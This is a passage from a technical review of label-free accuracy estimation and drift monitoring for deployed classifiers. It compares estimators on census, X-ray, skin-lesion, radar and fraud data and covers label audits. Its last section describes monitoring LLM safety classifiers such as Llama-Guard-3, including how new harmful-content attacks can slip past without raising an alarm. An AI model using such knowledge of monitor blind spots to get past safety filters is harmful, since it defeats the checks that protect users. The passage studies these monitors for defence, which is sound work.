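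Reweighting did well on the census data and badly here, but the two studies used different methods under that name. Białek and colleagues calculated weights from all the input features. Li and colleagues cite Mandoline for their version, which calculates weights from chosen slices of the data. The version in the radar study by Zang and colleagues sorts examples into bins by the classifier's confidence and weights each bin. This is close to looking up how often the classifier was right at each confidence level before the shift, so it has the same weakness as the confidence methods.

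In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) compared confidence methods on chest X-rays from three public collections. They trained a classifier on each collection for each of three conditions, then tested each of the nine classifiers on held-out images from its own collection and on the other two collections. The mean error in estimated accuracy was 0.7 points on the classifier's own collection and about 5 points on the others.

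Other measures were harder to estimate. CBPE failed badly on F1 and on positive predictive value, the share of positive findings that are correct. The team attributes this to the classifiers' poor calibration. A version of ATC with separate thresholds for positive and negative findings worked best overall. Temperature scaling brought no clear improvement.

Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on photographs of skin lesions. They trained the classifier on one collection and estimated its accuracy on seven others. Average confidence was off by 20.8 points, DoC by 15.3, ATC by 8.3, and ATC with temperature scaling and class-wise thresholds by 4.7. MOVAL's combination of several scores was off by 3.9 points.

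This test on real data mixed several kinds of shift. Ordinary moles make up 67% of the training collection, 34% of one test collection and 99% of another. The institutions may also have diagnosed borderline cases differently. The errors therefore don't show how accurate the estimators would be if only the camera changed.

### Changed class frequencies

The MOVAL paper also tests accuracy estimation when only rare classes remain. A classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, with the most common class 100 times as frequent as the rarest. Its accuracy was estimated under 95 artificial corruptions, first on test images from all ten classes and then on images from the two rarest alone.

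| Estimator | Error, all classes (points) | Error, two rarest classes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.6 | 57.0 |
| Average confidence with temperature scaling | 6.5 | 28.8 |
| DoC | 11.7 | 36.1 |
| ATC | 4.1 | 23.1 |
| ATC with temperature scaling | 5.0 | 21.5 |
| The same with class-wise thresholds | 2.8 | 14.3 |
| Average energy score, uncalibrated | 29.4 | 8.6 |

The energy score in the last row is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all logits, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It was one of the worst estimators on all classes and the best one tested on the two rarest. It probably gives low estimates everywhere, which happened to be close to the true accuracy where that was low. Its error with temperature scaling was 13.5 points on all classes and 39.4 on the two rarest. An estimator chosen from one column alone could be a poor choice for the other.

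Flühmann and colleagues changed class frequencies more gradually. They varied the share of X-rays showing pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) from 5% to 95%. All the estimates became less accurate as the share moved away from the original 38%.

Under label shift, the best method depended on the measure. Accuracy, F1 and positive predictive value change with the share of positive cases, and methods that estimate the full confusion matrix tracked these changes best, though still with high errors. Sensitivity and specificity, the shares of positive and negative cases that the classifier gets right, stay constant under label shift. Simpler versions of ATC and DoC estimated these two measures better, because the change in class frequencies still affected the confusion-matrix methods.

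Neither medical study tested methods that reweight by class, which are designed for this kind of shift. In Moreo's comparison, one such method had the best average rank under label shift but failed when the classifier was poor. It is therefore unclear how well it would work on these medical images.

### When the labelling rule may have changed

None of these comparisons measures how much each family of estimators overstates accuracy when only the labelling rule changes. If the inputs stay the same, every estimate does too, so such a test couldn't rank the methods by their ability to detect the change.

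How large this problem is in practice depends on how much the rule linking inputs to labels changes in real data. In the five comparisons between places from Liu and colleagues' study, listed in the earlier table, an estimator that handled the change in inputs perfectly would still have overstated accuracy by about 7 to 16 points.

A simulation by Flühmann and colleagues comes close to an injected rule change, although they call it covariate shift. They added two white bars to some X-rays so that, in 80% of the training images, the bars were present if the patient had pleural effusion and absent if not. They then made test sets in which this pattern held for anywhere from none to all of the images, while keeping the share of patients with effusion the same.

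If the pattern holds equally often in both classes, the change in what the bars indicate is large. With 38% of patients having effusion, the share of images with bars that show effusion is

0.38 × 0.8 / (0.38 × 0.8 + 0.62 × 0.2) = 71%.

The share is zero when the pattern never holds. The bars don't affect the correct label when the fluid is plainly visible on the X-ray, but when the X-ray is doubtful they change the probability of effusion, so p(y | x) changes. All the estimators partly tracked the fall in accuracy, but they overestimated accuracy when images that broke the pattern became more common and underestimated it when such images became rarer than in training.

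Reweighting can give a less accurate estimate than assuming no change. This happened after the database fault in Leest and colleagues' customer data, because reweighting treated the fault as a change in the population.

Zang and colleagues made radar recordings once an hour over almost three days in November 2022, while the sea state varied. They expect changing waves to alter p(y | x) as well as the inputs, but they didn't measure how much of the shift came from each.

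Most methods overstated accuracy when the detector was doing badly. Reweighting by confidence had a mean error of 32.0 points with two classes and 36.0 with five, similar to the errors of average confidence and DoC given earlier. All these averages give rare severe failures as much weight as common mild ones, so the error in a typical hour may have been much smaller, though a monitor is needed most in the bad hours.

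Optimal transport avoided most of the overstatement, and a short proof helps explain why. Take the distance between the predicted classes and the class frequencies it assumes. By the triangle inequality, this distance is at most the sum of two others: from the predicted classes to the output probabilities, and from those probabilities to the assumed frequencies. The first of these is the error rate implied by average confidence, the second is the error rate estimated by optimal transport, and the first is never larger than the second. Therefore

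estimated error ≥ half the distance between predicted and assumed classes.

In the spam example, the filter marks 50% of messages as spam and the reference share is 18%. This 32-point distance means the estimated error must be at least 16%, however confident the filter is, and the actual estimate was 30.3%. The minimum helps only if the assumed class frequencies are roughly right. They were roughly right in the radar data, where the same buoys stayed in view and the team added a simulated target to the recordings.

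The team also trained each radar detector on one hour and tested it on all the others, including earlier ones, so the test wasn't a forecast from past to future. Two of the eight training hours were on the last morning, and the detectors trained on them were tested almost entirely on earlier recordings.

### Label agreement is missing from the comparisons

None of these comparisons includes agreement with the recorded labels of nearest neighbours. The vicinal risk proxy, described earlier, averages confidence over neighbours rather than labels.

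The best indirect evidence on label agreement is the result for reweighting by input on the census data. Label agreement is roughly reweighting with weights from neighbour counts, so it could plausibly do well there too. But Białek and colleagues estimated their weights with boosted decision trees. Unlike the trees, a neighbour search needs a common scale for age and occupation, and a poor choice of scale could increase the error by more than the small differences between the leading methods.

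Reweighting's poor results on images and radar are weaker evidence of how label agreement would perform. Label agreement could do better, because a neighbour search in a good embedding uses much more information than weights based on confidence, but it might not, since an embedding can group images by hospital or camera.

Of the methods in these tests, the optimal transport method of Leest and colleagues is the most similar to label agreement. Both take labels from matched reference records, but optimal transport has to use the whole reference set and can't use any record more than its share. It did well under the database fault but badly when the mix of customers changed.

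The spam example shows how much this matters. Suppose we match 1,000 deployment messages one-to-one with 1,000 reference messages. Only 200 of the 500 B messages can be matched with B messages, so the other 300 receive the labels of A messages, of which 5% are spam. The filter calls all 500 spam, and the estimated accuracy is

(500 × 0.95 + 200 × 0.70 + 300 × 0.05) / 1,000 = 63%.

Label agreement can use each B message several times, and it gives the correct 82.5%. Transport's poor result under a changed population therefore doesn't apply to label agreement. When only the labelling rule changes, label agreement with old labels fails, as do the other estimators, and this is clear without an experiment.

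The census data are public, so label agreement would be fairly easy to add to that benchmark. It would be worth running with k = 1 and k = 10 and with more than one distance measure.

### How benchmarks flatter the estimators

Artificial corruptions are easy to produce, so they can outnumber real shifts. In MOVAL's classification tests, 190 of the 197 shifts were artificial, and the other seven were skin-lesion collections. A plain average over all shifts would have given those seven almost no influence. The overall error is instead an average over the three tasks, so the skin-lesion task gets a third of the weight.

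The same study shows that tests on artificial shifts can greatly understate an estimator's error on real ones. One network marked the pixels in brain scans that belonged to a stroke lesion. MOVAL's combined score estimated the network's F1 with an error of 2.1 points on artificially altered scans and 25.5 points on scans from 12 other scanners. For prostate scans, the corresponding errors were nearly equal, at 1.7 and 1.6 points.

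Choosing settings on the test shifts also makes a method look better than it would be in use. FRAP's developers report its error for four ways of setting CLIP's temperature, and the one they recommend has an average error of 6.5 points. Picking the best of the four for each of the 18 groups after seeing the true accuracies would lower the average to 4.6 points. The developers didn't choose settings this way, but the calculation shows that hindsight about one parameter can remove almost a third of the error. MOVAL's combined score uses a different set of methods for each task and measure, described as an ensemble of "the best methods". If MOVAL's developers chose these methods using the test shifts, some of the score's advantage comes from hindsight.

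Many papers report correlation instead of error. Deng and colleagues compare 12 scores by R², after fitting a line to the true accuracies of the test sets. If accuracy varies between test sets with a standard deviation of 15 points, an R² of 0.95 still leaves errors with a standard deviation of 15 × √0.05, or 3.4 points. That is small compared with the range of accuracies on a benchmark with severe corruptions, but larger than the changes one wants to detect in a deployed classifier whose accuracy varies by only 2 points from month to month.

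Results also depend on which classifiers the benchmark includes. *ALSA* (2025), which introduces a logit-based estimator, reports an error of 2.3 points for ATC on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, while the FRAP comparison reports 14.1 points. The FRAP comparison included networks saved at different stages of training, which may explain part of the difference. An estimator's error on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its error on another classifier, even with the same kind of images.

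Benchmarks would be more useful for monitoring if they included a baseline that assumes accuracy has not changed, as Białek and colleagues and Leest and colleagues do. Without it, readers can't tell whether an estimator improves on that assumption. It would also help to report overestimates separately, since these errors keep a failing classifier in use. Mishra and Liu report both how often an estimate is too high and by how much.

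### Typical errors and worst cases

The table gives errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points unless marked otherwise. The typical errors come from Białek and colleagues for census data and from the FRAP comparison for images. The figures for reweighting by class come from Moreo. The worst cases are the highest errors on a single test in the studies cited so far. They come from the radar and MOVAL studies, the FRAP comparison, and earlier tests by Chen and colleagues (sentences) and by Roschewitz and Glocker (house numbers and hard photographs). Most of these worst cases are averages over several classifiers, so the error for a single classifier can be larger.

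| Family | Main assumption | Typical error | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour label agreement | Neighbours have the same label probabilities | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reweighting by input | p(y &#124; x) unchanged, inputs covered | 1.0 standard errors (census) | 17.9 (sentences) |
| Reweighting by confidence or slices | Accuracy within each slice unchanged | 13.8 (images) | 36.0 (radar, five classes) |
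| Reweighting by class | Inputs within each class unchanged | 3.1 (one unbalanced dataset) | 32.5 (yeast proteins) |
| Average confidence | Calibrated in deployment | 12.3 (images) | 57.0 (two rarest classes) |
| PAPE | p(y &#124; x) unchanged, inputs covered | 1.0 standard errors (census) | Not reported |
| ATC | Old confidence threshold still fits | 8.5 (images) | 49.5 (house numbers) |
| Optimal transport to class frequencies | Class frequencies unchanged | 7.7 (images) | 31.7 (hard photographs) |
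| Disagreement between training runs | Ensemble calibrated in deployment | 14.9 (images) | 31.3 (natural image variants) |
| FRAP with CLIP | Old threshold on the combined score still fits | 6.5 (images) | 12.4 (handwritten digits) |

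## Checking an estimate with a few labels or late ones

### What 100 labels can settle

The two versions of the spam filter's deployment data look identical without labels, but a few labels are enough to tell them apart. Suppose a team picks 100 messages at random from the second version and has someone read them. The filter's true accuracy there is 67.5%, so its measured accuracy on such a sample has a standard deviation of

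√(0.675 × 0.325 / 100) = 4.7 percentage points.

A typical sample gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 77%, which excludes the label-free estimate of 82.5%. About nine in ten samples of this size would exclude it.

The new labels come from the current labelling rule, so the team doesn't have to assume anything about how the data shifted, as long as it chooses the messages at random and labels them correctly. It can't simply use whatever labels are available, because those may not be a random sample. For example, a bank that wants to include declined payments in its sample would have to approve a small random share of them and accept some losses.

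A small labelled sample can reveal only large errors in an estimate. Narrowing the interval to two percentage points either side takes about 2,100 labels. With twelve independent monthly samples, there is a 46% chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true accuracy. For repeated checks, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* recommends confidence sequences, which are wider intervals that stay valid however often one looks at the results.

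### Correcting a proxy with the labelled sample

A labelled sample can also correct a proxy instead of replacing it. Let s be the proxy's value for one input, such as its label agreement or confidence, and let c be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. With N deployment inputs, n of them labelled at random,

estimated accuracy = (1/N) Σ s over all inputs + (1/n) Σ (c − s) over the labelled ones.

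The first term uses all the unlabelled data, and the second measures the proxy's bias. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. For a simple average, it is the difference estimator that survey statisticians have long used.

Suppose the random sample from the second version contains 46 A messages and 54 B messages, and the filter is right on 44 and 22 of them. The labels alone give 66%. The proxy averages 82.5% over the whole batch and 0.46 × 95% + 0.54 × 70% = 81.5% over the sample, so the estimate is

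82.5% + (66% − 81.5%) = 67%.

This is slightly closer to the true 67.5%, because the proxy corrects for the surplus of B messages in the sample.

When unlabelled inputs far outnumber labelled ones, the variance of the estimate is about Var(c − s)/n, compared with Var(c)/n for the labels alone. Since

Var(c − s) = Var(c) − 2 Cov(c, s) + Var(s),

the proxy saves labels if Cov(c, s) is more than half of Var(s). In other words, a line that predicts c from s must have a slope above one half. The proxy's average can be far from the true accuracy, as long as its value tends to be higher where the classifier is right.

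| Data | Var(c) | Var(c − s) | Labels needed, compared with no proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.144 | 0.129 | 11% fewer |
| Second version | 0.219 | 0.166 | 24% fewer |
| Filter right on 40% of A and 70% of B | 0.248 | 0.301 | 21% more |

The proxy saves more labels in the second version, where its average is 15 points too high, than in the first, where its average is correct. In the last row, the rule for A has changed instead, and the proxy is highest where the filter is usually wrong. Using the proxy there adds noise, although the estimate is still right on average.

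Multiplying s by a weight in both terms avoids this loss. The best weight is Cov(c, s)/Var(s), which reduces the variance to Var(c) × (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between c and s. In the second version, the weight is 2.2 and the saving rises to 34%. If the proxy is useless, the weight is about zero and the formula gives the plain audit result. Estimating the weight from a small sample adds a little error.

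The reference data that the proxy uses must not include the audit labels. Otherwise, with k = 1, each audited message is its own nearest neighbour, so label agreement always matches the true result and the correction is always zero.

### Choosing what to label when drift is local

A random sample contains few labels from a small region. If the labelling rule changes for 1% of inputs, 100 random labels will include none from those inputs 37% of the time. The change affects overall accuracy by at most one percentage point, but the classifier may be failing completely for one group of customers or one machine.

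Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, divide the labelling budget between places where the model has recently made large errors and places nobody has checked for a while. Their method, PASS, repeats these steps:

1. Pick past labelled examples with probability proportional to their squared error, and request labels close to them. If three examples have errors of 1, 1 and 3, the third has a 9/11 chance of being picked.
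2. Divide the input space into cells and propose cells at random. With 400 cells, after at least 400 time steps, PASS accepts a cell last visited 100 steps ago with probability 100/400, and always accepts one last visited 400 or more steps ago.
3. Summarise the new errors, for example by the average of the largest few, and raise an alarm if a running average of this summary exceeds a limit.

The second step ensures that the method never permanently stops sampling a cell. In simulations with two to eight input variables and 20 labels per step, PASS detected sudden changes affecting 1% of the input space with an average delay 39% shorter than that of random sampling. The alarm limits for both methods were set to give one false alarm per 200 steps. Detection was still slow. In one two-variable test, with a change twice as large as the noise, the delay was 41 steps, or more than 800 labels, when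 a fifth of the budget went to exploration, and 64 steps when four fifths did.

Another test of PASS used British electricity prices, with a model of 2020 prices and new data from the 2022 energy crisis. PASS could use only 8 of the 48 half-hourly prices each day. It raised alarms in March and August, as did a monitor that used all 48, while random sampling missed the March change. The labels PASS selected also showed that the model was failing mainly between 16:00 and 17:00.

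These experiments used models that predict numbers. Pyeon and colleagues expect the method to carry over to classifiers but didn't test this.

A plain average over labels chosen this way gives a biased estimate of accuracy. If 80% of the audit labels in the second spam version came from B, the filter would be right on only 51% of them. Weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of selection restores the correct 67.5%, but those chances are hard to calculate for PASS. It is easier to label a small random sample to measure accuracy and use the remaining labels for the search.

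### Scoring past estimates when labels arrive

Late labels can't measure today's accuracy, but they show how accurate earlier estimates were. Suppose labels take three months to arrive and the rule for B changes at the start of April. The label-free estimate stays at 82.5%. From April to June, the team can check only estimates from before the change, and those still look accurate. In July the labels for April arrive and show that the true accuracy was 67.5%. The team can then subtract 15 points from its July estimate, and the result is correct if nothing else has changed since April.

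The team has to save each estimate when making it. If the team recomputes April's label agreement in July, with newer labels among the neighbours, the result will probably look better than the estimate it relied on.

Incomplete labels can also mislead. Suppose 300 of 10,000 payments are fraud, customers report half of the frauds within a month, and the team counts every unreported payment as genuine. One classifier flags 200 frauds and no genuine payments for review, without blocking them, and another flags nothing. Their true accuracies are 99% and 97%. After a month, both appear to be 98.5% accurate, because half of the first classifier's correct flags look like false alarms and half of the frauds the second one misses look like correct predictions.

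If half of all frauds usually surface within a month, the team can double the first month's counts to estimate the totals. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* lists this kind of extrapolation among its possible indicators but doesn't test it. The extrapolation works only if customers report fraud as quickly as before and the early cases resemble the late ones.

### Detectors that give an alarm but no accuracy

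A drift detector's alarm can tell a team when to pay for labels, but it doesn't say whether accuracy is 80% or 60%.

*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) introduced MD3, a method that tracks the share of inputs near the classifier's decision boundary. For an ensemble of models, these are the inputs for which the averaged probabilities of the two classes differ by at most 0.5. MD3 raises an alarm if the share moves more than two standard deviations from its reference value in either direction. It then requests a batch of labels and retrains the classifier only if accuracy on that batch has fallen.

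They compared it with a detector that monitors only the inputs, on four streams of spam, phishing and network-attack data. They counted an alarm as false if the labels then showed no significant loss of accuracy.

| Stream | Accuracy, never retrained | Accuracy, MD3 | Accuracy, all labels used | MD3 alarms (false) | Input-only alarms (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 57.5% | 87.3% | 90.6% | 2 (1) | 2 (1) |
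| SpamAssassin | 67.0% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 2 (1) | 4 (3) |
| Phishing | 86.9% | 91.7% | 92.9% | 1 (0) | 4 (2) |
| Network attacks | 79.6% | 89.4% | 90.1% | 1 (0) | 2 (1) |

MD3 raised two false alarms, compared with seven for the input-only detector, and needed labels for 5% to 19% of each stream. But it missed one of the two changes that the detector with all labels found in the phishing data. In one artificial test, the data moved far from the boundary and the error rose by 50 points, while the share of inputs near the boundary hardly changed.

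*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model, the student, to imitate the classifier's predictions. In deployment, it raises an alarm if the student's predictions start to differ from the classifier's more often. The student learned to imitate the classifier on the old inputs, so it should do this less well on new ones.

The tests of STUDD used 19 data streams and counted the labels each method requested for retraining, rather than its false alarms. STUDD requested the fewest of the four label-free detectors, but its classifiers also had the worst average rank for predictive performance. It never raised an alarm on a bicycle-rental stream where the classifier's predictions became hardly better than chance. Detectors that received true labels late did better on average, even when half of the labels never arrived. The delay in that comparison was at most 500 examples,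 much shorter than the months a bank may wait for labels.

More recent work has made input monitoring faster and its false-alarm rate easier to control. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express, 2025) splits the training, reference and deployment data into matching batches. It measures how far each training batch is from its reference batch and from its deployment batch, then uses a paired t-test to check whether the two distances differ on average. The test's significance level, such as 5%, sets the intended false-alarm rate when the inputs haven't changed.

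Batching reduces computation because the time to compute some distances grows with the cube of the number of examples. For 5,000 examples, comparing 50 batches of 100 takes about 1/2,500 of the computation needed to compare the full sets at once. As Tan and colleagues state, the method can still detect only drift that changes the inputs, and the significance level does not limit how often harmless changes raise alarms.

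### Fraud decisions with delayed outcomes

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) tests label-free monitoring on 590,540 online payments, of which 3.5% were fraud. It trains a simple classifier on the first 30 days of data, then tracks the classifier's scores, inputs and uncertainty over five more 30-day periods, to which it adds artificial drift.

The monitors detected the drift in all five periods when the inputs changed, whether or not the labels changed too. They missed it in all five when the paper relabelled a growing share of frauds as genuine without changing the inputs.

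The paper combines the monitors' results into a score for how far the available evidence can support decisions. Its weights are 20% for the share of decisions with known outcomes, 30% for label freshness, 30% for the classifier's reliability and 20% for how well the old data represent the new. The score drops further if too few outcomes are known or reliability is too low. Freshness after t days is exp(−0.02t), so it falls to 0.55 after 30 days and 0.05 after 150. The table compares the scores computed from the monitors with those computed from the true labels.

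| Days | From monitors, with or without changed labels | From true labels, no added drift | From true labels, labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 60 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 90 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 120 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 150 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The monitors' score falls even without drift, because labels become older and scarcer. This is a useful reminder that an old validation result deserves less trust, but the fall is built into the formula. Freshness and the share of known outcomes account for half the weight and are identical in both calculations, so the two scores would move together even if the monitors were uninformative. The weights are also the paper's own choice, and the score can't be read as an accuracy. The paper recommends checking true labels at intervals shorter than the longest time a team could tolerate an undetected change.

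### Safety classifiers monitored by predicted class

Companies that deploy language models often use a second model, a safety classifier, to label each prompt and response as safe or unsafe. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, monitor such classifiers separately for each predicted class. A wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. If the classifier misses a new attack, the share of messages it blocks may not change.

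One method trains a small model on the classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that each verdict is right under a company's own policy. It reverses verdicts that are probably wrong. It also counts the estimates below 0.5 and below 0.95 in each class, and raises an alarm if these counts stay above their usual level.

They tested the alarms on Llama-Guard-3 by gradually adding one of ten kinds of harmful content that the small models hadn't seen in training. The comparison included a standard test for changes in the classifier's scores and a version of ATC they had adapted to raise alarms.

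| Monitor | Attacks detected | Median share of attack traffic at the alarm | False alarms on unchanged traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-specific estimates | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| Test on classifier scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |
| Adapted ATC | Not reported | Not reported | 90 of 90 |

The new monitor was slightly faster than the score test but had more false alarms. ATC failed because the share of traffic below its confidence threshold rose from 6.1% in the calibration traffic to 7.3% in the later traffic, although the team had added no attacks. A 1.2-point offset might be tolerable in a single accuracy estimate, but it eventually triggers an alarm in a monitor that accumulates evidence over thousands of messages. The 90 runs reuse one stream of traffic, so they are weaker evidence than 90 separate streams would be.

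Sandoval and Topcu also prove that, for each verdict, the average estimated correctness equals the share of those verdicts that are correct, provided the estimates are calibrated on current traffic. This is the average-confidence argument applied to one class at a time. They warn that calibration can be lost when traffic shifts, but they didn't measure how much was lost. Without a shift, the mean gap between estimated and actual correctness was only 1.1 to 1.4 points. They retrain the small models on fresh labels after an alarm to restore calibration, but have to assume that it still holds between alarms.

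Each alarm led to an audit, which used 300 labelled examples for retraining and 300 more for checking the result. If the first audit failed, up to three more followed. In 79 of 100 simulated attacks, the updated system came within five points of its earlier standard on both missed violations and unnecessary blocks. The median number of labels used was 600. The labels came from GPT-5-Nano, a language model that agreed with human labels on 92% to 93% of examples, so the audits measured agreement with how that model applied the policy.

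Even 300 labels gave only a rough estimate of the share of violations caught, because most of the examples were harmless. In one audit, only 47 of the 300 were unsafe, so a single example changed the measured share by 2.1 points. The system failed that check but passed on a larger set of 2,820 examples.

The team also ran five sequences of successive attacks. After each attack was repaired, the monitor treated traffic from it as normal. Two sequences ended with an attack that raised no alarm and so triggered no audit, which left no labels to show whether the attack was doing harm. A small random audit on a fixed schedule would have provided some labels.
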